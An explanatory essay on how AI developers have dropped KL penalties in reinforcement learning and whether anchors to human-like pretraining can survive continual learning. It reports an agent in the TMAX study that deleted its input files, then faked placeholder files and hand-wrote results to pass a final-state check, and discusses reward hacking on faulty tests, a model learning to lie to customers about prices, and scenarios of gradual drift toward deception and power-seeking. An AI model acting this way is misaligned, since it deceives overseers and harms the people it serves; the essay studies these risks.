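A KL penalty constrains every update, whereas daily character training leaves a model free to learn between sessions. Several developers have removed the penalty so that their models improve faster. Most of them now limit how far a model moves from the copy that generated its latest training data, which stabilizes training but doesn't keep the model close to its pretraining.

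### Published recipes

The best-known argument for removing the KL penalty comes from *DAPO* (2025), a report by researchers at ByteDance, Tsinghua University and the University of Hong Kong. They used RL to teach Qwen2.5-32B, a base model, to solve competition maths problems with long reasoning. They argue that RL from human feedback should adjust a model's behaviour without moving it far from where it started, but that a model learning long reasoning moves far anyway, which makes the penalty unnecessary.

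When responses are long, a KL penalty summed over every token can become as large as the difference in reward between a right answer and a wrong one. DAPO, for example, allows responses of up to 20,480 tokens. If the trained model diverges from its reference by 0.1 nats per token, the divergence over a response of that length is 2,048 nats. Even at β = 0.001, the penalty is then about 2, which equals the difference between the reward for a right answer (1) and a wrong one (−1).

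A model can learn to solve a problem with a much smaller change. If the reference model solves it one time in a thousand, a model that always solves it can have a divergence of only ln(1,000), or 6.9 nats, which gives a penalty of 0.007 at the same beta. The other 2,041 nats would come from changes in how the model writes and reasons. Some of these changes, such as a habit of checking each step, probably help it learn, while others may be incidental, and removing the penalty permits both.

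The DAPO paper gives a good reason to expect the KL penalty to hinder training, but it doesn't show that a model loses nothing without it. Its table of improvements attributes a rise from 30% to 50% on the 2024 AIME problems to five changes other than removing the KL term. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that without the penalty, the objective depends only on the expected reward, not on the base model, which makes severe forgetting possible. If the reward measures only maths, for example, a model can lose the ability to write a letter without scoring any lower.

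*GLM-5* (2026), a report by Zhipu AI and Tsinghua University on a model with 744 billion parameters, states that the developers removed the KL term from the RL method they started with "to accelerate RL improvement", but gives no figure for the gain. Removing the term also saves memory, because training no longer needs a second copy of the model as a reference. At two bytes per parameter, that copy would take up about 1.5 terabytes.

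Moonshot's recipes from Kimi K2 to Kimi K3 have neither a KL penalty nor a reference model, according to Lambert. K2 did use the loss on hand-selected samples described in the section on replay, so a developer without a KL penalty may still use other anchors.

The most direct test comes from *TMAX* (Ivison, Yin and colleagues, 2026), a recipe for training agents that work by typing commands into a computer terminal. Training runs often collapsed after about 300 steps. Lambert, who worked on the recipe, says that a small KL penalty made the collapses less severe but also lowered the reward, so the final version omits it (β = 0). He doesn't say how large either effect was. The team found other ways to prevent collapse, including higher numerical precision in the model's last layer and more attempts at each task. Making the simulated computers more reliable could by itself let a run train smoothly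 to 1,000 steps instead of collapsing at 300.

The finished 9-billion-parameter model also improved outside its training tasks. Its score on AIME problems, with a terminal available, rose from 72.2% to 93.3%. A developer who sees results like this has little reason to worry that the model is forgetting maths.

DeepSeek kept the penalty, but *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) reports that the best strength of KL penalty varies by subject, and that in some subjects, such as maths, a weak penalty or none can work better. This conclusion is more careful than DAPO's, which rests on maths alone. An unusual route to a maths answer does no harm, since the answer can be checked, but the same freedom is riskier when a model is advising someone on a divorce.

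DeepSeek also added the correction that GRPO's KL term leaves out. Without it, the term can put a very large weight on tokens that the current model has almost stopped using. If the reference model gives a token a probability of 10% and the current model gives it 0.01%, the term pushes the token's probability up with a weight of 999. DeepSeek found that these pushes add noise and make training unstable. Some of the trouble developers have had with KL penalties may therefore come from a faulty estimate of the KL divergence, not from the anchor itself.

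### Limits relative to the sampling model

In RL, the model learns from responses written by an earlier copy of itself, and the older that copy is, the less reliable the update. DAPO makes 16 updates from each batch of responses. In GLM-5's training on agent tasks, one set of machines generates responses while another updates the weights, so the model may change several times before an agent finishes a task. The two sets of machines also run different software, which can give slightly different probabilities for the same token even when the weights are identical.

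Small mismatches of this kind can ruin a training run. GLM-5 has a component that selects the most relevant earlier tokens, and fast versions of it can select different tokens when run twice on the same input. With those versions, performance fell drastically after a few steps of RL, so the developers switched to a slightly slower version that always selects the same tokens. Lambert says that in TMAX, instability grew once an agent took more than ten turns on a task and was absent below five. He thinks drift from the model that generated the samples is now the main cause of failure in training agents, ahead of drift from the starting model.

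Developers therefore compare the current model with the sampling model, token by token or response by response, and ignore data where the two differ too much. DAPO clips the ratio of a token's probabilities under the two models, so a good response stops pushing a token's probability up once the token is 28% more likely than it was under the sampling model. TMAX instead ignores a token if its two probabilities differ by more than 0.1. This rule keeps a token that has gone from 1% to 5%, a fivefold increase, but ignores one that has gone from 50% to 65%.

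DeepSeek-V3.2 applies its rule to whole responses, and only to those that scored below average. Its developers think that a model learns most from its own mistakes, but that mistakes it would no longer make can mislead it.

None of these rules keeps a model near its starting point, because each limits change relative to the model that produced the current batch of responses, and that model is newer with every batch. If each batch moves a token's probability right up to the limit, a token that starts at 1% can pass 90% after 19 batches under DAPO's rule (0.01 × 1.28¹⁹ > 0.9) and after nine under TMAX's. Real training is usually much slower because each update is small.

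*Target Policy Optimization* (2026) shows that a KL penalty can help stabilize training even when there is no pretraining to preserve. The networks in its controlled experiments start from scratch, but the researchers still gave GRPO a KL penalty toward the model that had generated the samples. Without it, the error rose during training when the reward came only at the end of a task. To judge whether a recipe's KL penalty keeps a model close to its pretraining, readers therefore need to know which reference model it uses.

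The recipes compare as follows:

| Recipe | KL penalty toward a reference model | Limit relative to the sampling model |
|---|---|---|
| DAPO | None | Stops raising a token once it is 28% more likely |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | Yes, with a strength that varies by subject | Ignores below-average responses that the model has moved away from |
| GLM-5 | None in reasoning RL | Ignores tokens whose two probabilities differ by too large a ratio |
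| Kimi K2 to K3 | None, according to Lambert | Ignores tokens outside a set range of ratios |
| TMAX | None | Ignores tokens whose probability has changed by more than 0.1 |

### Rewards, rivals and open weights

Better rewards have made the KL penalty seem less necessary. It was originally used to stop a model from exploiting errors in a reward model, and DAPO avoids a reward model by checking the final answer against the correct one. Lambert gives this as the main reason the penalty now plays a smaller part. Shenfeld and colleagues also found that on-policy training tends to reach solutions near the starting model without any penalty.

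But checkable rewards are unreliable when the checks are faulty. Ivison and colleagues used another language model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to review the 14,601 tasks they had generated for TMAX. It flagged 76% of them for tests that an agent could pass without fully doing the work, and another 11% because the answer or the tests were already on the machine. It found only 8% free of faults. Repairing or removing the faulty tasks raised the trained model's score on one benchmark from 59.8% to 65.6%.

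They also lightly checked the trained model for cheating and found two clear cases. In one, the agent accidentally deleted the documents it was supposed to process. It then created placeholder files with the same names and wrote the results by hand, reasoning that the evaluation probably checked only the final state. Both attempts scored zero. Nobody tested whether a KL penalty would have prevented them, and it might well not have, since the human writing used in pretraining includes many examples of people covering up mistakes. Still, the cases weaken the argument that a penalty is unnecessary when rewards are checkable.

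Competition also pushes developers to loosen the anchors. *DeepSeek-V3.2* says that the gap between closed and open models was widening in late 2025, and attributes this partly to open developers spending too little on post-training. DeepSeek responded by raising its own post-training budget to more than 10% of the cost of pretraining. Longer RL gives a model more time to move away from its starting point, and a weak penalty that mattered little in a short run can stop further progress in a longer one.

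Newer skills also have fewer precedents in human text. *Kimi K2.5* (2026) describes a model that splits a complex task into parts and directs many agents working on them at once. Little human text shows one author doing that, so a reference model trained on such text offers little useful guidance. The penalty then looks to a developer like a drawback with no benefit, although an unanchored model could drift furthest from human behaviour on such unfamiliar work.

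Developers of open-weights models can't enforce an anchor after release. A KL penalty is part of a training procedure, so it doesn't constrain later training. Anyone who downloads the weights can keep training them for as long as they like, toward any reward and with no reference model, as Cursor was free to do when it built Composer 2.5 on Kimi K2.5. A licence can restrict what users are allowed to do, but it doesn't make any kind of training technically harder. Independent research notes titled *Kimi K3* report that K3's weights have a more restrictive licence than the software released with them.

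This matters more as open models approach the best closed ones. Moonshot AI announced a 2.8-trillion-parameter model in *Kimi K3* (2026) and promised to release the full weights by July 27, 2026. According to *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026), K3 was very near the frontier at release, and only Claude Fable 5 did better on one test of knowledge work. K3's size offers some protection because few people can afford to retrain all of it. However, training adapters takes far less hardware.

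A company that keeps its model close to a tested version will therefore face rivals that don't. It is unclear how much business it would lose. Developers give almost no numbers for the gains they report from dropping the penalty, and in the small trial by Kaczér and colleagues, a penalty with β = 0.1 lowered the maths score by only three points. Competitive pressure may be strong because developers believe the penalty greatly reduces performance, even if it doesn't.

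### Reasons to keep some anchor

In some experiments, a KL penalty improves the results that developers hope to improve by removing it. *ReToolSQL* (2026) trained a small Gemma 4 model to turn questions into database queries. Without a penalty, the model's entropy (a measure of how spread out its probabilities are) fell from about 0.40 to 0.10 within 40 steps, and its accuracy soon levelled off. The model was generating nearly the same response every time, so it had little new to learn from. In another run, the researchers set the penalty's weight, β, to 0.005 for the first 40 steps, 0.001 for the next 40, and zero after that. Accuracy in this run kept improving well past the point where the first had stalled.

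*Improved Visual-Spatial Reasoning via R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) reports a similar result for questions about space and distance. Removing the KL penalty easily led to collapse, and a β of only 0.0001 prevented it. The researchers suggest that this may be specific to their kind of problem. Zhang and colleagues' moving reference also beat DAPO in most of their comparisons.

These results make it hard to argue that a KL penalty always reduces capability, but they are weaker evidence for anchoring a model to human text. At β = 0.0001, moving 100 nats from the reference lowers the reward by 0.01, so the penalty can stabilize the early steps but can't prevent changes that raise reward by much more than that. The penalty in *ReToolSQL* is scheduled to end at zero, and a moving reference is designed to let the model leave the original behind. The penalties that help training are mostly temporary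 or very loose, which is nearly the opposite of what a model that learns for years would need.

Developers do have commercial reasons to use a firmer anchor. Customers notice when an update makes a coding assistant better at running servers and worse at explaining a contract. Shen and colleagues found that even training on a single kind of task can cause a model to lose abilities.

A model that stays close to a tested version is also easier to trust. Suppose a bank approves an assistant after three months of trials. If the assistant's weights then change every day with no limit on the total change, the bank will soon be using a model that differs substantially from the one it tested. Anchoring the assistant to the approved version would let the bank rely on its trials for longer, though it would still have to repeat some tests because a serious change can occur even when the average divergence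 is small. This is probably the strongest commercial argument for a fixed reference, and it favours using the approved version as that reference rather than the base model.

### Putting abilities back

GLM-5's developers let the model move freely during reasoning RL and then repaired the damage. They trained the model in stages, first on reasoning, then on agent tasks, then on general conversation, and each stage could erode what an earlier one had taught. In a final stage, they used the last checkpoints of earlier stages as teachers. The model answers prompts from a teacher's own training set, and each token it writes earns

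ln( teacher's probability / model's probability ).

The average of this quantity over the tokens the model writes is the negative of KL(model, teacher). The final stage therefore minimizes the same kind of divergence as an ordinary KL penalty, but without a competing task reward. The developers dropped the KL term to speed up learning, then brought it back at the end with different reference models.

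Other developers try to limit forgetting in other ways. *KAT-Coder-V2 Technical Report* (2026), from the Chinese video company Kuaishou, describes training five separate experts, for areas such as web search and terminal work, and then combining them into one model through distillation. DeepSeek-V3.2 also learns from specialist models. Its developers then train it on reasoning, agent work and human preferences in a single stage of RL, because training on them in sequence tends to cause forgetting.

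These methods take substantial resources, which shows that developers care about forgetting. But the teachers are specialists and post-trained checkpoints, and for GLM-5 the prompts come from the teachers' RL training. None of these methods compares the finished model with the base model on text such as a diary, a quarrel or a bad poem. A model could recover every skill its teachers had while losing much of what it learned about people in pretraining, and the developer would have no reason to notice.

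GLM-5's developers observed that a model trained only on model-written responses drifts toward a recognizable style, often wordy and formulaic. So in the general stage of RL they added responses by skilled human writers, which they call "stylistic and qualitative anchors". They also reward replies that sound natural and show empathy. This is the clearest case among these recipes of a developer trying to keep a model human-like. But it concerns how the model sounds in conversation, and an agent that writes warm, natural messages could still invent the contents of a deleted file.

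Developers sometimes give up a release because of a model's conduct. Reuters reported in September 2026 that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, after the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. Another model, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November. OpenAI accepted a delay, which counts against the idea that competition overrides everything else. However, a test before release is a different safeguard from an anchor, and a failed test doesn't show what, if anything, limited how far the model moved during training.

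Closed laboratories publish little about how they train their best models. The DAPO paper complained in 2025 that OpenAI had concealed key details of its reasoning models, and that even DeepSeek's R1 report left some out. The trend away from KL penalties is therefore documented only among developers who publish their methods, most of them Chinese companies and academic groups. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI may have dropped the penalty too, or they may use stronger anchors than outsiders know about.

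## Whether anchors can hold through open-ended learning

Even a laboratory that wants to keep a firm anchor may have to give it up if its models are to discover things that nobody has written down. The case that anchors will fail in the long run goes like this:

1. The most valuable continual learning creates knowledge that is absent from human text.
2. A language model can acquire such knowledge only by changing its weights.
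3. An anchor tight enough to keep the model human-like would block those changes.
4. Developers will therefore loosen the anchor.
5. The pretrained prior then wears away as the model goes on learning.

Steven Byrnes, who works on the safety of brain-like AI, argues for the first two of these claims in *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn* (2026) and *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (2026), where ASI stands for artificial superintelligence. Anchors are not his main subject. He doubts that language models can do open-ended learning at all, and expects a different kind of AI to do it first. His claim that they would need weight updates is a fallback in case he is wrong about that. *AI 2027*, a scenario from April 2025 about the next few years of AI, gives the most detailed picture of the prior wearing away.

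### Knowledge that nobody has written down

Byrnes distinguishes keeping track of new information from building new knowledge. His examples of systems that build knowledge are AlphaZero, a program that got better at board games by playing against itself, and the human brain. In both, experience permanently changes the system, and later learning builds on earlier learning. He points out that no set of notes would let a 15-year-old do the work of the 35-year-old expert she might become. He also imagines sealing a group of geniuses in a datacenter for the equivalent of 100 years. They would come out with new sciences and new schools of philosophy without receiving any new data.

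Byrnes argues that training on human text can't teach a model to learn open-endedly, even though the text contains many records of people learning. In his thought experiment, a transformer (the kind of network behind current language models) is trained to predict another program's moves as that program learns the Atari game Breakout over a million rounds of practice. Developers then freeze the transformer's weights. To imitate the learning itself, the transformer would have to reproduce with fixed weights what a million weight changes did to a different network. Similarly, he thinks a language model can imitate a person as he is today, or as he would be after a month of studying category theory, but not the learning that happened during the month.

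If he is right, the rule for open-ended learning has to come from code that changes the weights, and imitating people provides only the starting point. He grants that a model might imitate a few steps of learning, and he doesn't think the argument rules out language models reaching superintelligence.

The claim that the most valuable learning goes beyond human text is more plausible for a research laboratory than for most customers. A booking agent, for example, has to learn a hotel's rules, which somebody has written down or easily could. A commenter on Byrnes's essay argued that even automating AI research might need few new concepts, because statistics, deep learning and other relevant fields are already well developed.

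### Whether notes could replace weight updates

Byrnes defends the need for weight updates with another thought experiment. Developers remove everything connected with linear algebra from a model's training text, then put linear algebra textbooks in its prompt. He predicts that the model could not answer hard questions that go beyond the books. A model produces each token in one pass through a fixed number of layers, and he argues that a single pass is too short to work out what a matrix is, then matrix multiplication, then eigenvectors. He thinks written notes would not help, because the next pass reads them with the same weights, whereas a human student would change as she studied.

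The commenter replied that notes carry the results of one pass into the next, so a good explanation could save later passes most of the work. RL might even teach a model to write explanations that suit its own early layers. Nobody has tested this. Byrnes also cites language models' difficulty with unfamiliar ideas, but he was writing in March 2026, and evidence of that kind goes out of date quickly.

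*Cortex* (2026) offers a useful way to state the disagreement. It measures what a text in the prompt is worth by

gap = score with the text − score without it.

A model might answer 20% of questions about a company's software correctly on its own, and 80% when it can read the manual. That 60-point gap is a memory failure, and a developer can try to move the manual's contents into the weights without harming the model's other work. If the model scores 20% either way, the gap is zero and the model may lack the ability. Byrnes expects a truly new science to produce a gap near zero. Most office work is probably more like the software example, so *Prosaic Continual Learning* could be right that notes are enough for most practical purposes, even if Byrnes is right about new sciences.

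*Decoupling Memory from Context* (2026) shows that if an agent rereads all its notes at each update, the total amount of rereading can grow with the square of the number of updates. An agent that adds 1,000 tokens after each task would have 10 million tokens of notes after 10,000 tasks, and would have read about 50 billion tokens along the way. Retrieving only the relevant notes avoids most of this rereading, so developers don't have to update weights just to reduce it.

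A model could also store what it learns in a form that is neither text nor weights. The fictional models in *AI 2027* feed their activations back into their early layers and keep long-term memories as lists of numbers. A token carries about 17 bits, while the activations consist of thousands of numbers. A memory like this might overcome the limit Byrnes describes even with frozen weights. But people couldn't read it as they can read notes, and freezing the weights would no longer ensure that the model behaved much as it did in testing.

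### Mathematics and sales compared

Byrnes gives a general reason to think a tight anchor would block open-ended learning. He thinks imitating people gives language models almost all their abilities and also keeps them from being ruthless. To get far beyond human knowledge, he argues, developers would need training that selects whatever achieves a goal, and he expects such training to produce ruthlessness by default. One commenter objected that RL already makes up a growing share of training, and that a system built on imitation might keep human-like goals as it became more capable.

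The changes an anchor blocks also depend on what the model is learning. Suppose two models train for months with a KL penalty toward a fixed reference at β = 0.01. One works in a new field of mathematics and receives a reward of 1 for each correct proof, while the other sells insurance and receives 1 for each sale.

If the new field's notation and methods are so unlike the reference model's training data that a proof diverges from the reference by 0.3 nats per token, a 1,000-token proof diverges by 300 nats. Suppose also that the reference model falsely tells 2% of customers that the price goes up tonight, and that this claim raises the average reward of a conversation by 0.05. With a KL coefficient of 0.01, the optimum multiplies the odds of the claim by exp(0.05/0.01), or about 148, so the model makes it in 75% of conversations.

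| What the model learns | Gain in average reward | Divergence | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| To write proofs in the new field | At most 1 | 300 nats | 3 |
| To lie about the price in 75% of conversations | 0.037 | 2.4 nats | 0.024 |

The penalty stops the model from learning the mathematics but not from telling the lie, because human text already contains such lies but no proofs in the new field. The figures are invented, but the difference in scale is realistic because a new way of writing affects nearly every token, while a lie can take one sentence.

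The divergence for the proofs could be much lower if both models had the same textbook in context, since the reference model would then assign the notation a higher probability. But that works only if a model with frozen weights can understand the textbook, which Byrnes denies. If he is right, a uniform KL penalty is a serious obstacle, but otherwise the model has less need to change its weights. The claim that anchors block learning is therefore most plausible where weight updates are necessary.

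A developer doesn't have to apply the penalty uniformly, though. The first model could learn freely from mathematical work while a KL penalty or replay preserved its behaviour in ordinary conversation. People can learn a science without their character changing, and if the model has spare capacity, there is no obvious reason why learning new proofs should make it less honest or kind.

Exempting the new work from the penalty doesn't help when the new work is sales, because the reward applies to the same conversations in which the model might mistreat people. Raising β to 0.1 would keep the lie to 3.3% of conversations, but it would limit a clear comparison of two insurance policies just as much, if that also began at 2% and earned an extra 0.05. To stop only the lie, the developer needs some way to recognize it, and could then deduct reward for it. Suppressing the lie would also lose the company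 about 3.6 sales per hundred conversations, so the company has a reason not to look hard for it.

Adapters may have the same bias. Transformer compares them to sticky notes in a book and suggests that no manageable number of notes could turn a cookbook into a motorcycle repair manual. An adapter might therefore be too small to store a new science, but it would have room for a habit of lying about prices.

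Some subjects are more likely than mathematics to change a model's values. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* describes value systematization, in which an agent comes to see its old values as special cases of a simpler one, as some people do when they become utilitarians. The philosopher Derek Parfit came to believe that personal identity is just psychological continuity, and then argued that it makes no sense to care greatly about one's own future welfare and not about other people's. A model that worked on ethics or consciousness could revise its values in a similar way, for better or worse, even if its training never rewarded bad behaviour. A KL penalty on its everyday conversations would resist the resulting changes in behaviour, including any that people would welcome.

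### Whether developers would loosen the anchor

Developers have already dropped KL penalties for gains they barely quantify, so they would probably loosen an anchor to get new mathematics or a cancer treatment. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* gives mathematics and cancer research as examples of work that might need unbounded updates. It predicts that developers will release open-source agents with unbounded updates once continual learning is common. If those agents were much more capable than bounded ones, other companies would be tempted to follow.

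A company could keep its unbounded learner for internal research and a few trusted partners, and give everyone else tested snapshots. Most customers would then use a fixed model, though it would come from a learner with no firm anchor. Developers also have little reason to loosen an anchor for jobs that a model can learn from notes. *Angles of attack for continual learning safety* therefore recommends work on methods that would make learning through text more competitive.

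### How the prior might wear away

In *AI 2027*, a fictional company successfully trains its model to act as a helpful, harmless and honest assistant, but further training on agentic tasks gradually distorts this identity. The model stops counting convenient turns of phrase as lies, and comes to treat lying as acceptable when a task requires it. It also begins to pursue some instrumental goals, such as acquiring resources or impressing people, for their own sake, because tracing them back to their original purpose takes computation and sometimes gets in the way. In the next model, more intensive training makes the original identity unrecognizable. That model's main drives are to write code that works, find problems quickly and use resources well, and it has less explicit drives to gain knowledge and power.

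A moving reference would do little to stop such gradual changes. A fixed reference would resist them more, but a narrower idea of honesty might change the model's outputs only in borderline cases, which add little to an average divergence. The scenario presents its account as a best guess, and the supplementary *AI Goals Forecast* lists several other possibilities, including that the model ends up with the goals its developers intended.

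Byrnes has a more general reason to expect the prior to fade. A system that learns without outside help needs some way to decide which new ideas to keep, or its errors will accumulate. He thinks that decision has to depend on what the ideas achieve, and that the influence of pretraining would be "diluted away" over subjective centuries. Dilution would be slow if it depended only on the volume of text. A model learning from a billion tokens a day would take more than 42 years to match the 15.5 trillion tokens of Kimi K2's pretraining. But some kinds of training change behaviour far more per token than others, and Byrnes is considering much longer periods.

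A developer can also keep the share of human text from falling to zero by replaying it as a fixed fraction of the training data, such as 5%, for as long as the system runs. The text's influence on what the model does as an agent can still change, though.

Another reply to Byrnes is that a learner's existing values shape what it learns. One commenter pointed out that people interpret experience through their existing values, choose subgoals that fit them, and often notice when pursuing a subgoal has harmed something they care about. A model could similarly check what it has learned against its current character. The commenter thought it more likely than not that character training and prompting, continued throughout learning, would keep such systems well behaved. But a model whose idea of honesty had already narrowed would approve its own evasions. People have some protection against this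 because, as Byrnes notes, evolution gave them social instincts, whereas a language model's nearest equivalent is in its weights, which the learning changes.

Byrnes replied that character training depends on pretraining. A promise to be honest leads a model toward honest behaviour because, in human text, honest behaviour usually follows such promises. As the weights move away from their pretrained state, the same amount of character training may correct less, and the model would settle further from its target character. Replaying human text might therefore help indirectly by preserving the associations that character training relies on.

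A frozen copy of the original model could judge the learner, but Byrnes thinks strong training would lead the learner to find and exploit the judge's errors. He also thinks weak training, such as RL with the usual KL penalty, might eventually fail to pull back a model that had drifted too far.

*Will AI systems drift into misalignment?* (Clymer, Westover and Khandelwal) examines how quickly drift might defeat fixed tests of alignment. In one simulation, each of 10,000 agents has its own probability of becoming misaligned at every step. Tests remove the detectably misaligned agents, and new aligned agents with traits drawn from the remaining population replace them. Fast-drifting agents disappear first, so the decline in alignment slows and follows the logarithm of the number of steps. But if few of the initial agents drift slowly, more undetectable misalignment builds up before the decline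 levels off. In another simulation, training corrects the misalignment a detector finds, but each correction makes the detector slightly less reliable.

Clymer and colleagues conclude that their hypothesis of inevitable drift is probably false for current language-model agents. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero without teaching it to be harmless or honest, yet its written reasoning appears mostly benign. This is evidence against rapid drift, although it comes from a single finite training run. Clymer and colleagues also mention friends whose values have hardly changed in a decade. They still worry that drift could speed up as agents train for longer, and that more capable agents will be better at hiding it.

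### Critics who place less value on the prior

Rich Sutton, a Turing Award winner who helped pioneer reinforcement learning, wants agents that rely much less on human text. He founded Oak Lab with his former student Khurram Javed. Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* describes their goal as agents that learn continuously from their own experience "rather than from us". Sutton thinks language models represent about a quarter of intelligence. He and Javed also think the world is vastly more complex than any agent, so an agent has to keep updating its approximations of it. On that view, a fixed reference model goes out of date.

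The Decoder's *The next leap in AI depends on agents that learn by doing* traces Sutton's position to his 2019 essay on the "bitter lesson", in which he argued that systems that learn with massive computing power eventually beat systems that people build their own insights into. He illustrates learning from experience with a video of a baby exploring its toys, according to NUS News' *Experience beats knowledge*. But a baby is born with the social instincts that Byrnes considers important. An agent that started without human text would have only the drives its designers gave it, and no human-like character for an anchor to preserve.

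Amii's *The OaK Architecture* (2025) outlines Sutton's proposed design, in which every component learns continually. The system also learns a step size for each weight, which controls how far an update moves that weight. A weight that mattered for old skills could end up with a tiny step size, which would protect it much as elastic weight consolidation does by penalizing changes to important weights. But the system would protect whatever had proved useful in its own experience, whether or not it was human-like.

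Sutton also calls catastrophic forgetting "totally curable". If he is right, developers of language models will have less reason to use anchors. They use replay mainly to protect skills, and any protection it gives the model's character is largely a side effect. If developers replaced replay with a cure that preserved only skills, the model's character would lose that protection.

Other critics want to keep AI safe but doubt that a human-like persona can do it. *I'm Bearish On Personas For ASI Safety* accepts the persona selection model for the sake of argument and grants that Claude seems aligned today. But pretraining data contains no examples of superintelligent AI, so if RL made Claude superintelligent, the model would have to extrapolate how such a Claude would behave. People who grew wiser over thousands of years might arrive at values that we would endorse now. A model that grows by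 earning rewards for programming and maths problems develops very differently, so its values would probably end up somewhere else. An anchor to human text wouldn't fix this, because the people who wrote that text weren't superintelligent.

One reader replied that people who enhanced their own intelligence would have no example to follow either. Another didn't expect the model to suddenly have to guess how a superintelligence behaves. This reader thought the motives strengthened by post-training would mostly persist, and that the main danger was bad motives the model had hidden until it became powerful. A third suggested building trustworthy AIs that do safety research at roughly human ability, instead of aligning a superintelligence directly. Under that plan, an anchor would only need to hold while the models stayed close to human ability, where pretraining offers plenty of examples of how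 a decent person behaves.
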